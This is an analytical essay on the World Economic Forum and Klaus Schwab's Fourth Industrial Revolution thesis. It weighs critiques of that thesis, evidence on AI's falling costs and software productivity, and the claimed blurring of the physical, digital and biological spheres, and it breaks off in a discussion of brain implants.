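# The World Economic Forum's Fourth Industrial Revolution and its approach to governing AI

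## The World Economic Forum and its argument about technology and government

Klaus Schwab, the German engineer and economist who founded the World Economic Forum, gave the name Fourth Industrial Revolution to the technological change that he dates from about 2000. In his account, it follows the revolutions of steam, electricity and computing, and artificial intelligence (AI) is one of its main drivers. Schwab argued that because the new technologies move so fast and reach so far, governments can no longer regulate them alone and from above, and that companies and civil society (campaign groups, charities, unions and similar bodies) must help govern them. The Forum, a Swiss foundation that brings business and political leaders together, most famously each January in the Alpine town of Davos, has built programmes on that argument, some of them about AI. Several governments have meanwhile passed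 binding AI laws of their own, so it now matters in practice whether Schwab's reasoning is sound.

### What the Forum is and who pays for it

Schwab was a business professor at the University of Geneva when he founded the organisation in January 1971. The following month he invited 450 executives from Western European firms to Davos to introduce them to American management practices. The organisation was first called the European Management Forum and dealt mainly with management in its early years. After the system of fixed exchange rates collapsed and the Yom Kippur War broke out in 1973, the organisers widened the programme to economic and social questions and invited political leaders to the January 1974 meeting. The organisation took its present name in 1987.

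The Forum is an independent, not-for-profit foundation under the Swiss Civil Code. A Swiss foundation holds assets for a stated purpose. It has no shareholders and, unlike an association, no voting members. The Forum's highest body is a Board of Trustees, with people from business, politics, academia and civil society, and a Managing Board under the president runs the daily work. In 2015 the Swiss government recognised the Forum as an "other international body", which did not make it an intergovernmental organisation.

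Companies supply most of the World Economic Forum's money. According to its *Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025), partnerships and memberships brought in 287 million Swiss francs in the year to June 2025, 5.7% more than the year before, and the number of partner companies reached a record 925. The Forum also receives registration fees and donations. A typical member is a global company with a turnover above five billion dollars. Members pay to take part in meetings, projects and initiatives, and the fee rises with their level of involvement. In 2011 a basic membership cost $52,000 a year and a "strategic partnership" $527,000, and the Forum has raised its prices since. Critics usually point out that the Forum recommends a larger role for companies in making rules while getting most of its income from them.

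The Davos meeting of January 2025 drew nearly 3,000 leaders from more than 130 countries, but leaders pass no laws there, and no country has to carry out what a panel recommends. In its *Annual Report 2025–2026* (2026), the World Economic Forum says its role is to "facilitate shared understanding". A Davos week typically produces contacts, announcements and coalitions that companies and governments can choose to join. In 2025 these included a partnership that uses data against forced labour and an initiative on clean fuels. More than 80 business leaders also met Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, to discuss reconstruction.

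Governments have sometimes done more serious business at Davos. Greece and Turkey signed a declaration there in 1988 that helped them avoid war, and in 1994 the Israeli foreign minister, Shimon Peres, and the Palestinian leader, Yasser Arafat, reached a draft agreement on Gaza and Jericho. In both cases the parties held the authority and the Forum provided the venue. The Forum's own power is softer. It chooses the themes that several thousand influential people spend a week discussing, and some of them adopt its phrases.

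### Who has led it since Schwab

Schwab chaired the Forum from its founding until April 2025. On 21 April, the World Economic Forum (2025) announced that he had left the chair and the board with immediate effect, as he entered his 88th year. The trustees made their vice-chairman, Peter Brabeck-Letmathe, a former head of Nestlé, interim chairman and set up a committee to find a successor.

Whistleblowers had alleged financial irregularities and a toxic workplace, and Brabeck-Letmathe resigned in August 2025 after four months in the role, citing what he had observed himself. An investigation by two law firms found no evidence of material wrongdoing by Schwab. The board then appointed Larry Fink, who heads the American asset manager BlackRock, and André Hoffmann, vice-chairman of the Swiss drug company Roche, as interim co-chairs.

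The presidency also changed hands. Børge Brende, a former foreign minister of Norway, stepped down in February 2026 amid scrutiny of his contacts with the convicted sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The World Economic Forum's *Press Statement from Co-Chairs André Hoffmann and Larry Fink* (2026) thanked Brende and named Alois Zwinggi interim president and chief executive. By September, the World Economic Forum's annual report listed Zwinggi without the word "interim".

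On 4 December 2026 the trustees voted unanimously to offer the post of permanent chair to Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, who has sat on the Forum's board. According to Morningstar's *World Economic Forum Offers Chair Job to Christine Lagarde* (2026), she should start in the second half of March 2027, though the exact date still depends on the bank's procedures. She leaves the bank on 7 February, nearly nine months before the end of her eight-year term, according to Xinhua's *Christine Lagarde elected chair of World Economic Forum* (2026). Fink and Hoffmann stay on as co-chairs during the transition.

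### Where the idea came from

The "fourth" in "Fourth Industrial Revolution" came from German manufacturing. At the 2011 Hannover trade fair, promoters introduced the term "Industry 4.0" for a programme of networked, automated factories, in which machines, parts and computer models of the plant exchange data so that a manufacturer can tailor products to individual customers. Schwab adopted the number and extended the idea beyond manufacturing. He set it out in a *Foreign Affairs* essay in December 2015 and expanded it into a book, which the Forum published on 15 January 2016, days before an annual meeting on the theme "Mastering the Fourth Industrial Revolution". The World Economic Forum's *Shaping the Fourth Industrial Revolution to Benefit All* (2016), the press release for the launch, said that the book explored the meeting's theme and that the meeting was to work out how people could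 benefit from the change.

Schwab (2016) says that he and his collaborators wrote *The Fourth Industrial Revolution* in less than three months to have it ready for Davos. Much of the material came from the Forum's projects and gatherings, and he meant the book to serve as a framework for the Forum's future activities. He also thanks the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, whose book *The Second Machine Age* (2014) had argued that digital technologies were reaching the point where their full effects would appear.

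In October 2016 the Forum announced a Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution in San Francisco to work on policy questions raised by new technologies. By mid-2025 the network had 22 members, including new centres in Berlin, Kyiv, Medellín and Riyadh. In the annual report for that year, Brende wrote that the world economy was entering "the Intelligent Age", though the centres kept the older name.

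Schwab's numbering rests on a short history of technology. Before the industrial revolutions he places an agrarian one, some 10,000 years ago, when people domesticated animals and moved from foraging to farming. The industrial revolutions then replaced muscle power with mechanical power, and in the fourth, he writes, "enhanced cognitive power is augmenting human production". His dates and technologies are these:

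| Revolution | Dates | Technologies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | About 1760 to around 1840 | Railways and the steam engine | Mechanical production |
| Second | Late 19th century into the early 20th | Electricity and the assembly line | Mass production |
| Third | From the 1960s | Semiconductors, mainframe computers (1960s), personal computers (1970s and 1980s), the internet (1990s) | The computer or digital revolution |
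| Fourth | From the turn of the 21st century | A mobile and far more widespread internet; smaller, cheaper and more powerful sensors; AI and machine learning | Fusion of physical, digital and biological technologies |

These revolutions overlap. Schwab points out that in 2016 nearly 1.3 billion people, 17% of the world, still had no electricity and so had yet to experience the second revolution in full, while about 4 billion had no internet access and had yet to experience the third. The third and fourth also share underlying technology. The internet of the 1990s belongs to the third and the mobile internet to the fourth, which builds on the digital revolution.

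### The argument in four steps

Schwab does not lay out his case as a numbered proof, but the book contains one, and it runs as follows.

1. **A new revolution has begun.** Schwab knows that some academics regard the same developments as a continuation of the third revolution. He answers that "a fourth and distinct revolution is underway", and gives as his grounds its velocity, its breadth and depth, and its effect on whole systems.

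2. **It fuses the three spheres.** Smart, connected machines are only a part of it. Breakthroughs in gene sequencing, nanotechnology, renewable energy and quantum computing are arriving at the same time, and what sets this revolution apart is "the fusion of these technologies", which act on one another across the physical, digital and biological spheres. In one of his examples, designers combine computational design and 3D printing with synthetic biology to make objects that can grow and change.

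3. **It moves too fast and too widely for top-down regulation.** In what he terms the "old world", officials had time to study an issue and then write a suitable framework, in a linear process that followed "a strict top-down approach". He concludes that "this is no longer possible". Authorities are "often overtaken by events", the round-the-clock news cycle leaves them less time to think, and they work in a world of almost 200 states. Power is also passing from governments to looser networks and to private actors.

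4. **So governance must be agile and must involve all stakeholders.** "Agile governance is the response", Schwab writes, meaning that regulators should adapt their rules continuously and understand better what they regulate. To do this they "need to closely collaborate with business and civil society".

The fourth step calls for agility and for bringing in other parties, and the two rest on different premises. The argument for agility is that officials must be ready to revise rules if technology changes while they are still drafting them. The argument for bringing in other parties concerns the technology's breadth. Schwab reasons that when a technology cuts across industries and borders and nobody can foresee its course, no single group knows enough to steer it, so governments, business, academia and civil society share a responsibility to understand it together. Someone could therefore accept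 the case for revising rules more quickly but reject the case for giving companies a part in writing them.

Schwab expects regulation to play a decisive role in how technologies spread, as it did in earlier industrial revolutions, and writes that governments have "never been more necessary". He worries that they will keep working in ways that no longer suit the task. He held a version of the fourth step long before he wrote the other three. He traces the principle of bringing business, government, civil society and others together to a "multistakeholder theory" that he first proposed in a book in 1971, the year he founded the Forum.

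### The basic vocabulary

AI governance means the rules, institutions and practices through which people decide how to build, sell and use AI systems, and who is responsible when one causes harm. It includes government actions such as statutes and court rulings, but also technical standards, a clause in a hospital's contract with a software supplier, and a company's internal policy on which models to release.

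Only some of these rules are binding. Binding law, or "hard law", places a duty on someone and lets a court or regulator enforce it. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, for example, a company that markets a prohibited system can face a heavy fine. Non-binding guidance, or "soft law", sets out recommended conduct and depends on persuasion, reputation and habit. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, adopted AI principles in 2019 that governments endorsed, but no regulator can fine anyone for ignoring them. A company's public promise to test its models before release is also voluntary, unless a legislature turns it into a duty. Soft law can become hard law over time, because lawmakers borrow from it. EU lawmakers, for instance, aligned the Act's definition of an AI system closely with the OECD's.

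Who makes a rule and whether it is binding are separate questions. In multilateral governance, states make rules with one another, through treaties or in bodies such as the United Nations. Companies and campaigners may lobby the delegates or give evidence, but only governments vote and sign. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, opened for signature in 2024, is a multilateral treaty. In multistakeholder governance, companies, civil society and experts participate alongside governments. A stakeholder is anyone with an interest in the outcome. The most commonly cited example is ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names. Businesses, engineers and user groups develop policy there, while governments advise through a committee. Consultation alone does not make a process multistakeholder, since nearly every legislature hears from the companies it is about to regulate.

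These distinctions are independent of each other. The OECD's principles are multilateral but not binding, while ICANN's policies come from a multistakeholder process and bind the firms that sell domain names, because those firms have signed contracts to follow them. Schwab's fourth step is mainly about who takes part. He asks governments to create "the rules, checks and balances" in collaboration with business and civil society. The result could be a statute or a code of conduct, and "collaboration" could mean anything from a public hearing to joint drafting.

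## Is there a fourth industrial revolution?

Schwab's argument begins with the claim that the changes since about 2000 differ in kind from the computer revolution before them. If they do not, governments face more of what they have dealt with since the 1960s, and the case for a new way of governing is weaker. He offers three ways to tell the two revolutions apart.

### The three marks

Schwab's first argument is about velocity. He holds that earlier industrial revolutions moved at a linear pace and that this one moves at an exponential pace. Linear growth adds the same amount every year, while exponential growth adds the same percentage, so the yearly gains keep getting bigger. He attributes the exponential pace to the world's dense interconnection and to new technology that produces newer and more capable technology.

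Breadth and depth come next, which Schwab called "scope" in his *Foreign Affairs* essay. Breadth means that many technologies combine and disrupt almost every industry in every country. Depth means that they change "who" we are as well as what we do and how we do it.

The last mark, systems impact, is the transformation of entire systems, across and within countries, companies and industries. The essay names systems of production, management and governance. For example, a health service is transformed when it moves diagnosis out of hospitals and changes who does it and who pays, whereas a hospital that buys a better scanner improves only one part of the system.

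Schwab's evidence for velocity is mostly about how fast inventions spread. The spindle, his symbol of the first revolution, took almost 120 years to spread beyond Europe, while the internet spread around the world in less than a decade. Apple launched the iPhone in 2007, and by the end of 2015 there were as many as 2 billion smartphones.

As evidence of systems impact, Schwab compares the three biggest companies in Detroit in 1990 with the three biggest in Silicon Valley in 2014. Their revenues were similar, at $250 billion and $247 billion, but the Detroit companies employed 1.2 million people and the Silicon Valley companies 137,000. The Silicon Valley companies also had a much higher market value, $1.09 trillion against $36 billion. Schwab attributes the gap to digital businesses being able to serve one more customer at almost no cost, which lets them grow enormously without hiring in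 proportion.

Two of Schwab's colleagues at the Forum, Thomas Philbeck and Nicholas Davis (2019), later made a more careful case in *The Fourth Industrial Revolution: Shaping A New Era*. They address the objection that the new technologies all run on computers and therefore belong to the computer revolution. They reply that every industrial revolution builds on the one before. Computers needed the electricity grids and telecommunications of the second revolution, yet the third is still considered a separate revolution.

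They call the new revolution "epi-digital", meaning that its technologies build on digital ones already in place. Computers and networks transmit, store and process data, and the newer technologies use that ability to act on objects and bodies. Cheap sensors, machine learning and actuators (the parts that make a machine move) put computation inside physical objects. Combined with medical imaging and gene editing, they could change human bodies and minds.

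Philbeck and Davis also acknowledge that the term and the concept are "not especially academic in nature", and they leave it to historians and anthropologists to judge how to divide up the past. They treat the concept as a tool that helps people think about technology and spurs them to act together. That is a reasonable defence of a conference theme, but a concept can be useful without being true, and Schwab's conclusion about government follows only if a distinct revolution is actually under way.

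### What an industrial revolution is

Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of the word "revolution". Ian Moll, an education researcher at the University of the Witwatersrand, distinguishes them in *Debunking the Myth of the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2022). Many economists mean a short burst of technological progress in which new technologies replace old ones and the whole economy speeds up. Most historians of the first industrial revolution mean a change in the whole social and economic order, however long it took. Moll quotes the historian Lilian Knowles, who wrote in 1922 that the term is apt "because when accomplished the change was fundamental".

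Moll sides with the historians, and he derives his test from the case that everyone accepts. Steam engines and spinning machines were only part of what happened in Britain between 1760 and 1850. Merchants had long supplied distant markets through cottage industry, in which families spun and wove at home. When colonial demand outgrew what cottages could make, the same merchants built factories. Country people lost their livelihoods and moved to the towns, a working class formed, and enslaved people in the Americas grew the cotton. From this history Moll draws five features that any industrial revolution must show together, and he finds them again in the second:

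| Feature | First revolution, 1760–1850 | Second revolution, 1865–1914 |
|---|---|---|
| Widespread, connected innovations | Steam-powered textile factories | Cheap steel, electric power, petrol engines, industrial chemistry |
| A new labour process | Large machines in place of handwork at home | "Scientific management" and the moving assembly line |
| New labour relations and class institutions | Factory owners and a working class | Legal, nationally organised trade unions |
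| New community and social relations | Haphazard migration to factory towns | Urban planning, slowly improving housing and health |
| Global change in trade and power | Slavery in Atlantic trade, colonial markets | A single world economy under colonial empires |

In his view the third revolution, which he dates from 1969 to the present, also passes, and the supposed fourth does not.

Schwab's own definition of a revolution is nearly as demanding as this test, which could be disputed because it is drawn from a single British example. He writes that revolutions occur when new technologies and new ways of seeing the world trigger "a profound change in economic systems and social structures", and that the change may take years to unfold. By his own standard, then, a list of remarkable inventions does not establish a revolution.

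The word "fourth" is harder to defend than the word "revolution". The economist Carlota Perez counts five technological revolutions since 1771, the latest of which began in 1971, and another writer has extended her series to a sixth. Brynjolfsson and McAfee count two machine ages. Moll places no industrial revolution between 1915 and 1965, although that period included two world wars and a great deal of invention. These writers are all looking at much the same machines, but they disagree about how large a change must be to count separately.

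### How new the phrase and the technologies are

Others had announced a fourth industrial revolution decades before Schwab. Elizabeth Garbee, writing in *Slate* (2016) a week after the Davos meeting, traced the phrase to 1940, when Albert Carr used it to describe modern communications in *America's Last Chance*. Carr warned Americans that their democracy was in danger and proposed a technological revolution as the way forward. Others revived the phrase for atomic energy in 1948, for electronics in 1955 and for computers in the 1970s. In 1984 a writer credited it to the economic historian Walt Rostow, as a name for the information revolution.

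Schwab could still be right that a fourth industrial revolution has begun, even though five earlier announcements of one were premature. Those announcements show how easily people living through rapid change mistake it for a break in history. Schwab places several of the developments they described in his third revolution.

In *Why there is no technological revolution, let alone a 'Fourth Industrial Revolution'*, Moll (2023) searched more than 320 websites and some 150 journal articles for technologies attributed to the fourth revolution, then traced the history of the most popular ones. Artificial intelligence has been a research field since the 1950s. The first digitally programmed industrial robot started work in a Connecticut foundry in 1961, and a Japanese humanoid robot walked in 1973. Machine learning programs, which improve from data without explicit instructions for each case, also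 existed in the 1950s. Arthur Samuel had one that played draughts, and Frank Rosenblatt built the Perceptron, an artificial neural network that could learn patterns, in 1957.

The internet of things, a network of devices that exchange data without human help, dates back at least to the early 1980s. By then, engineers at Carnegie Mellon University had wired up a vending machine so that they could check from their desks whether it held cold drinks. Moll traces similar histories for big data, blockchain and the computer-controlled physical systems at the heart of Industry 4.0. He concludes that none of these is a groundbreaking invention of our time and that all of them evolved gradually out of the third revolution.

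Moll is right that these technologies have older roots, and this refutes the popular notion that they appeared from nowhere around 2000. But if old roots ruled out a new revolution, they would rule out the second one too. Moll himself notes that nobody invented steel or discovered electricity in that period. The important changes were that steel became cheap after 1865 and that companies began to generate power on a large scale. In the same way, the invention of the Perceptron in 1957 does not rule out AI in 2026 as part of a new revolution. Philbeck and Davis have the stronger argument, because what matters for any of these technologies is when it became cheap and capable enough to reorganise work, rather than when it was invented.

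Moll's figures on robots are stronger evidence than his genealogies. About 750,000 industrial robots were in use around 2000 and over 3 million by 2022, most of them fixed machines that weld or screw on parts. That is solid growth of roughly 6.5% a year, but it does not suggest that robotics has moved beyond the third industrial revolution.

### Velocity

Schwab's contrast between linear and exponential change fails as he states it. Garbee points out that anything growing by a constant fraction grows exponentially, so exponential growth is common. The first industrial revolution had plenty of it. By one estimate that Moll cites, a cotton spinner in 1800 could spin 200 times as much in a day as a spinner in 1700. At a constant rate, that is compound growth of about 5.4% a year.

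Schwab's diffusion figures have a different flaw, because by his own dates the internet belongs to the third revolution. Comparing its spread with the spindle's therefore shows at most that the third revolution spread faster than the first. The internet was also far from universal, since he counted 4 billion people as still offline. The smartphone is a better example, because he assigns the mobile internet to the fourth revolution.

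So exponential change is old, but AI is changing much faster than earlier technologies did. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, which David Roodman and Lynette Bye published for the research group Epoch AI in September 2026, estimates the lowest cost at each date of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test for AI models. It covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess.

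The cost of reaching a given test score fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025 a new OpenAI model could correctly answer 75% of the questions on a PhD-level science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

Roodman and Bye put this at four times the pace for DNA sequencing, six times the pace for computing power, 18 times that for lithium batteries and 54 times that for electricity in the century up to 1973. These are ratios between exponential rates, so they can be turned back into yearly changes:

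| Technology | Approximate fall in cost |
|---|---|
| AI at a given benchmark score | 13-fold a year |
| DNA sequencing | 1.9-fold a year |
| Computing power | 1.5-fold a year |
| Lithium batteries | 13% a year |
| Electricity, in the century up to 1973 | 4.6% a year |

Even a 4.6% annual fall in the price of electricity makes power more than a hundred times cheaper over a hundred years. Electricity, the technology that defines Schwab's second revolution, therefore also improved exponentially for a century.

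The price of AI falls fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, at about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold two years later. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, measures the trend from 2023, with only coarser evidence going back to late 2021. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from about threefold a year on one mathematics test to as much as a thousandfold. Even the lowest of these is faster than the fall for DNA sequencing.

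Nils Lehr, commenting on Epoch AI's estimate, objected that prices fall partly because investors cover AI companies' losses. That must be true to some degree. But a constant subsidy lowers a price only once. The subsidy would have to grow enormously every year to produce a steady fall of this size.

The table does not show that velocity is a property of Schwab's whole revolution. He lists AI alongside energy storage, biotechnology, robots and 3D printing, which move at very different speeds. Battery costs fall at a rate much closer to that of electricity in its heyday than to that of AI. Only AI's price has fallen at a record rate, and it did so in the 2020s, some two decades after his revolution is supposed to have begun.

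### Breadth and depth

The second industrial revolution sets a high bar for breadth. Between 1865 and 1914, inventors and engineers introduced the telephone, the practical light bulb, the power station, the skyscraper, the motor car, the diesel engine, transatlantic radio, the aeroplane and the first fully synthetic plastic. These technologies spread into streets and homes in several countries at once, and they were used in combination. Henry Ford's assembly line, for example, depended on interchangeable parts, which depended on accurate machine tools and cheap steel. Someone who lived from 1860 to 1920 could fairly have said that many technologies were reinforcing one another across almost every industry.

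Moll likewise argues that technologies converge in every era, as robotics and machine learning did in the 1980s, and that convergence in one part of industry does not amount to a revolution in society. He borrows a phrase from the historian Eric Hobsbawm, who described the inventions of the two world wars as an acceleration of change rather than a transformation. Jeremy Rifkin, who had written a book on the third revolution, objected in 2016 that digital technology had been combining separate fields for decades.

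Depth is harder to assess, because it is hard to say what would count as a change in "who" we are. If it means a change in how people understand themselves, the first industrial revolution produced one. The historian E. P. Thompson thought its outstanding fact was the formation of a working class, whose members came to see their interests as shared with one another and opposed to their employers'.

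Schwab does describe one development without precedent, the editing of genes that parents pass to their children. He treats it as something that is coming and that societies are not ready for. That is a good reason to prepare rules, but it is not evidence that a revolution was already under way in 2000.

### Systems impact

Change to economic and social systems is the most important criterion, because both Schwab's and Moll's definitions of a revolution require it. It is also the criterion for which Schwab had the least evidence when he wrote.

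If whole systems of production were changing for the better, output per hour of work should have been rising faster. The best-known sceptic is the economist Robert Gordon. *Revolution Evolution* (2016), Andrew Berg's review of Schwab's book for the International Monetary Fund, summarises Gordon's point that American productivity growth has slowed since 1970, apart from a brief boom that the internet brought in the 1990s. Schwab himself reports a slowdown during the period he calls the fourth revolution. American labour productivity grew by 2.8% a year between 1947 and 1983 and by 2.6% between 2000 and 2007, but by only 1.3% between 2007 and 2014. Growth in total factor productivity, which economists credit to better technology and organisation, slowed from 1.4% a year to 0.5%.

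One of Schwab's two answers is that the statistics leave out much of the gain, because many digital services are free or nearly free. If an app helps someone find a taxi ten minutes sooner, national accounts record little or none of the benefit. This is surely right about particular services, but it would explain a slowdown only if the unmeasured gain had grown a great deal after 2007, and he gives no figure for it.

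Schwab's other answer is that the productivity gains have not arrived yet. Leaders of businesses and governments tell him that they are struggling to reorganise around digital tools, and he expects the gains to follow once they succeed. Computers offer a precedent. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked on the mismatch between heavy investment in information technology and sluggish productivity, and the boom of the 1990s came later. But if organisations had yet to change, systems impact was still a forecast in 2016, even though Schwab had listed it among his reasons for thinking that the revolution was under way.

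Schwab also cites researchers at Oxford, who found that only 0.5% of American workers had jobs in industries that did not exist in 2000, whereas new industries had accounted for roughly 8% of new jobs during the 1980s. He takes this as a sign that the new technologies replace labour. It is at least as natural to conclude that they had so far created fewer new lines of business than the computer revolution had, which would weaken his case for a fourth industrial revolution.

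Much better evidence now exists for one industry, software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main platform for storing and sharing code. They followed three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types; agents that write and edit code alongside the developer; and agents that work on assignments alone.

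The researchers compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week one year earlier. A comparison within the same week would have been misleading because many apparent non-users were using AI privately. They tested the method on coding tools without AI.

Adopting all three generations raised the number of commits, the small bundles of changes that programmers save as they work, by 180%. The further a measure lay from typing and the closer to a finished product, the smaller the gain:

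| Measure of output | Level after adoption, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes sent for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

The authors attribute the pattern to weak links. Someone must still review the code, test it and decide to publish it, and AI had sped up those stages much less. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, at 0.25. A value well below 1 means that one can hardly replace the other.

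In a simplified version of their model, unlimited code raises output by only about 26% if human effort stays fixed. Let Y be the finished output of one stage, X the code that goes into it and H the human effort, with equal weights on X and H. An elasticity of 0.25 then gives Y = (½X^−3 + ½H^−3)^(−1/3). If X and H both start at 1, so does Y. As X grows without limit while H stays at 1, the X term vanishes and Y approaches the cube root of 2, about 1.26.

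The 30% rise in releases does not include any effect from agents that work alone. As Brian Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, a summary for the MIT Sloan School of Management, the researchers did not calculate one because those agents cannot release software directly. The study also leaves out software that companies build for internal use. However, when Demirer and colleagues looked at four large app marketplaces, they found more new apps since mid-2025 but no increase in the total use that new apps received in their first three months. They could not determine from the data whether many of the extra apps were poor or customers had not found them.

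A 30% increase in finished products within a few years is very large compared with national productivity growth of one or two per cent a year. It is modest by Schwab's third mark, since developers had mostly fitted AI into an existing way of working. Mert Demirer's diagnosis is that companies still run workflows from before AI, and Schwab heard something similar from his contacts about digital tools a decade earlier. The authors describe software as by far the most advanced application of generative AI, so other industries have probably changed less.

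### What AI's progress does to Moll's case

Moll finished the shorter of his two papers in 2022, before the current models existed, and some of it is now out of date. He accepted that AI had progressed rapidly but saw no grounds for calling this a revolution. He relied on an older picture of the field, describing a piece of AI as the mental model a programmer has in mind when writing a program. That description suits the hand-written systems of the twentieth century, but today's large models acquire most of their abilities by training on huge amounts of data, and no programmer had those abilities in mind in any detail. His history of machine learning more or less ends with the chatbots of 2000.

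He also wrote that driverless cars were not ready for public roads. Companies now carry paying passengers without a driver in several American and Chinese cities, though still within mapped service areas.

Moll's distinction between a technological revolution and an industrial one has held up much better. Of his five features of an industrial revolution, AI by late 2026 clearly satisfies the one about technology, judging by capability and cost. The labour process is changing in at least one occupation, as programmers move from writing code to checking what agents have written. App-based work such as driving for Uber comes closest to a new labour relation, and Schwab himself thought it called for new forms of employment contract. Nothing yet compares with the legal trade unions of the second revolution or the rush to the factory towns in the first. Those changes took decades, so if a revolution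 counts as one only when its change is complete, Schwab announced this one too soon and Moll was too quick to say that it is not happening.

The harder problem for Schwab is that the evidence since 2016 supports a narrower claim than his. One can believe that AI is revolutionary, perhaps on the scale of electricity, without believing in the Fourth Industrial Revolution he described, in which a dozen or more technologies, including AI, began to fuse around the turn of the century. The record-breaking fall in the price of AI began around 2021, when companies first sold access to large language models, and AI is a single technology that relies heavily on the chips and networks of the computer revolution. The prices of robots and batteries have not fallen comparably.

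Language models fit awkwardly into Philbeck and Davis's scheme. The scheme's new layer of technologies is supposed to go beyond processing information, but a model that turns text into more text or code is processing information. AI could still drive the wider fusion by designing drugs or controlling machines. In that case, historians may one day date the fourth industrial revolution from the 2020s.

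Whether this industrial revolution is the fourth matters less to Schwab's conclusion about government than he supposed. The third step of his argument depends on a technology that changes faster than officials can write rules and that reaches across most industries. AI is a much stronger example of that speed than any he could cite in 2016. But a government could respond with a law about AI alone, without accepting that 3D printing, new materials and gene editing all need a new style of rule-making for the same reason.

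## What it means for the physical, digital and biological spheres to blur

The second step of Schwab's argument, in his *Foreign Affairs* essay, is that the new technologies are fusing and so "blurring the lines between the physical, digital, and biological spheres". The claim matters to governments because most regulators oversee one kind of thing, such as cars, medicines or telephone networks. A new product that combines several kinds may end up with several regulators or with none.

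In his book, Schwab explains the spheres mainly by example. The physical group contains driverless vehicles, 3D printing, advanced robots and new materials. The digital group contains the internet of things, blockchain and platforms such as Uber, and the biological group contains gene sequencing, gene editing and synthetic biology (writing DNA to customise organisms). AI has no heading of its own and appears within the other technologies, steering cars and recommending cancer treatments. *5 ways of understanding the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (Davis, 2015) had earlier described the biological sphere more narrowly as "human beings ourselves", which leaves out the crops, cows and pigs that Schwab discusses.

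### Three readings of "blurring"

In the weakest sense, the spheres blur when tools from one become useful in another. Biologists, for example, use computers to analyse genes. This leaves the spheres as distinct as they were, since the computer is still a machine and the gene still belongs to an organism.

A stronger claim is that single products now have working parts in two or three spheres. One example is a chip implanted in the chest to regulate the heartbeat, though an engineer can still list which parts belong to which sphere.

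The strongest claim is that the distinction between the spheres no longer holds, so that some things cannot be sorted into one sphere or another, even part by part. Testing this requires a loose reading of "physical". Computers and animals are both physical objects, so on a literal reading the physical sphere contains the other two and there was never a line to blur. Schwab presumably means something like machines and inanimate matter.

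Most of Schwab's examples involve one field using another's tools. Gene sequencing depends on computing power, and IBM's Watson system could compare a cancer patient's scans and genetic data with the medical literature. Some printers follow a digital template to make skin or bone from living cells. Other examples combine the spheres in a single object. Companies attach radio tags to pallets to track them, and Proteus Biomedical and Novartis developed a pill carrying a tiny biodegradable device that sends data to the patient's phone.

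Only one of Schwab's examples, designers who "grow" objects that keep changing as plants and animals do, comes close to a collapse of the spheres. It blurs the line between things people make and things that grow. Farmers have been reshaping living things for some 10,000 years, so that line is much older and fuzzier than the one between the digital and the biological. Schwab's evidence therefore supports the two weaker readings, tool-sharing and hybrids, and the question is whether these are new.

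### Pacemakers, machine tools and insulin

In 1958 surgeons in Stockholm gave Arne Larsson the first fully implanted pacemaker, a small electrical circuit that sent pulses to his heart. Early pacemakers were not digital, so they joined only the physical and biological spheres. By the 1990s pacemakers contained microprocessors, and doctors could adjust them by radio from outside the body. Devices that combined all three spheres were therefore in routine medical use before the date Schwab gives for the start of the Fourth Industrial Revolution.

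In the Forum's *What is the fourth industrial revolution?*, Davis (2019) writes that this revolution is the first whose tools can become "literally embedded within us" and can purposefully change our genetic makeup. The claim about embedding is wrong, because pacemakers and cochlear implants came earlier, and Schwab himself mentions them as the beginning of implanted technology. The claim about genes is stronger. American doctors put a working gene into a patient's blood cells in 1990, but nobody had edited a gene that a child would pass on until a Chinese scientist announced in 2018 that he had done so. That is a real break with the past, but it happened within biology rather than between the three spheres.

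Digital control of physical machines is older than the pacemaker. In 1952 engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology demonstrated a milling machine that cut metal according to numbers on punched tape. A 3D printer works on the same principle but builds an object up from loose material instead of cutting it out of a solid block.

Human insulin was an early example of an industrial product made from written genetic information. In 1978 scientists in California used the protein's known structure to assemble genes for it from chemicals, then inserted the genes into bacteria, which made the insulin. American regulators approved the drug in 1982. Until then, diabetics had mostly injected insulin from the pancreases of cattle and pigs.

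Tool-sharing and hybrids both existed decades before 2000. A defender of Schwab can still say that both were rare then and are common now, which may well be true. But that is a more modest claim than saying that new kinds of thing have appeared, and it needs evidence of how much more common tool-sharing and hybrids have become.

### Robotaxis, brain implants, designed proteins and chatbots

In the World Economic Forum's *Why cybersecurity and physical autonomous AI must be governed together* (2026), Öykü Işık and Vanessa Evers make the best case that something about machines is new. They write that AI has "lived inside screens" for most of its history and is now moving into robotaxis, drones and humanoid robots. In their view, the decisive change is that one system now perceives, decides and acts.

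Their history is slightly oversimplified, because Shakey, a research robot in California, was planning its own routes around rooms by about 1970. But the comparison with the milling machine of 1952 supports their argument. That machine followed its tape and could not sense its surroundings, whereas a robotaxi can detect a cyclist and select a response. The robotaxi is a far more capable hybrid, but it is still a hybrid, since investigators can examine its cameras, software and brakes separately after a crash, and nothing in it is alive.

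Brain implants come closest to merging the three spheres. Some send pulses into the brain to suppress tremors, much as a pacemaker sends them to the heart. Others read signals from the brain. In 2004 surgeons placed electrodes in the brain of Matthew Nagle, who was paralysed from the neck down, and he learned to move a cursor by imagining that he was moving his hand. The software is trained to interpret the firing of particular neurons, while the patient learns which thoughts move the cursor. The electrodes, code and neurons remain easy to tell apart, but if the cursor lands on the wrong letter, it may be impossible to say whether the person or the program made the mistake.

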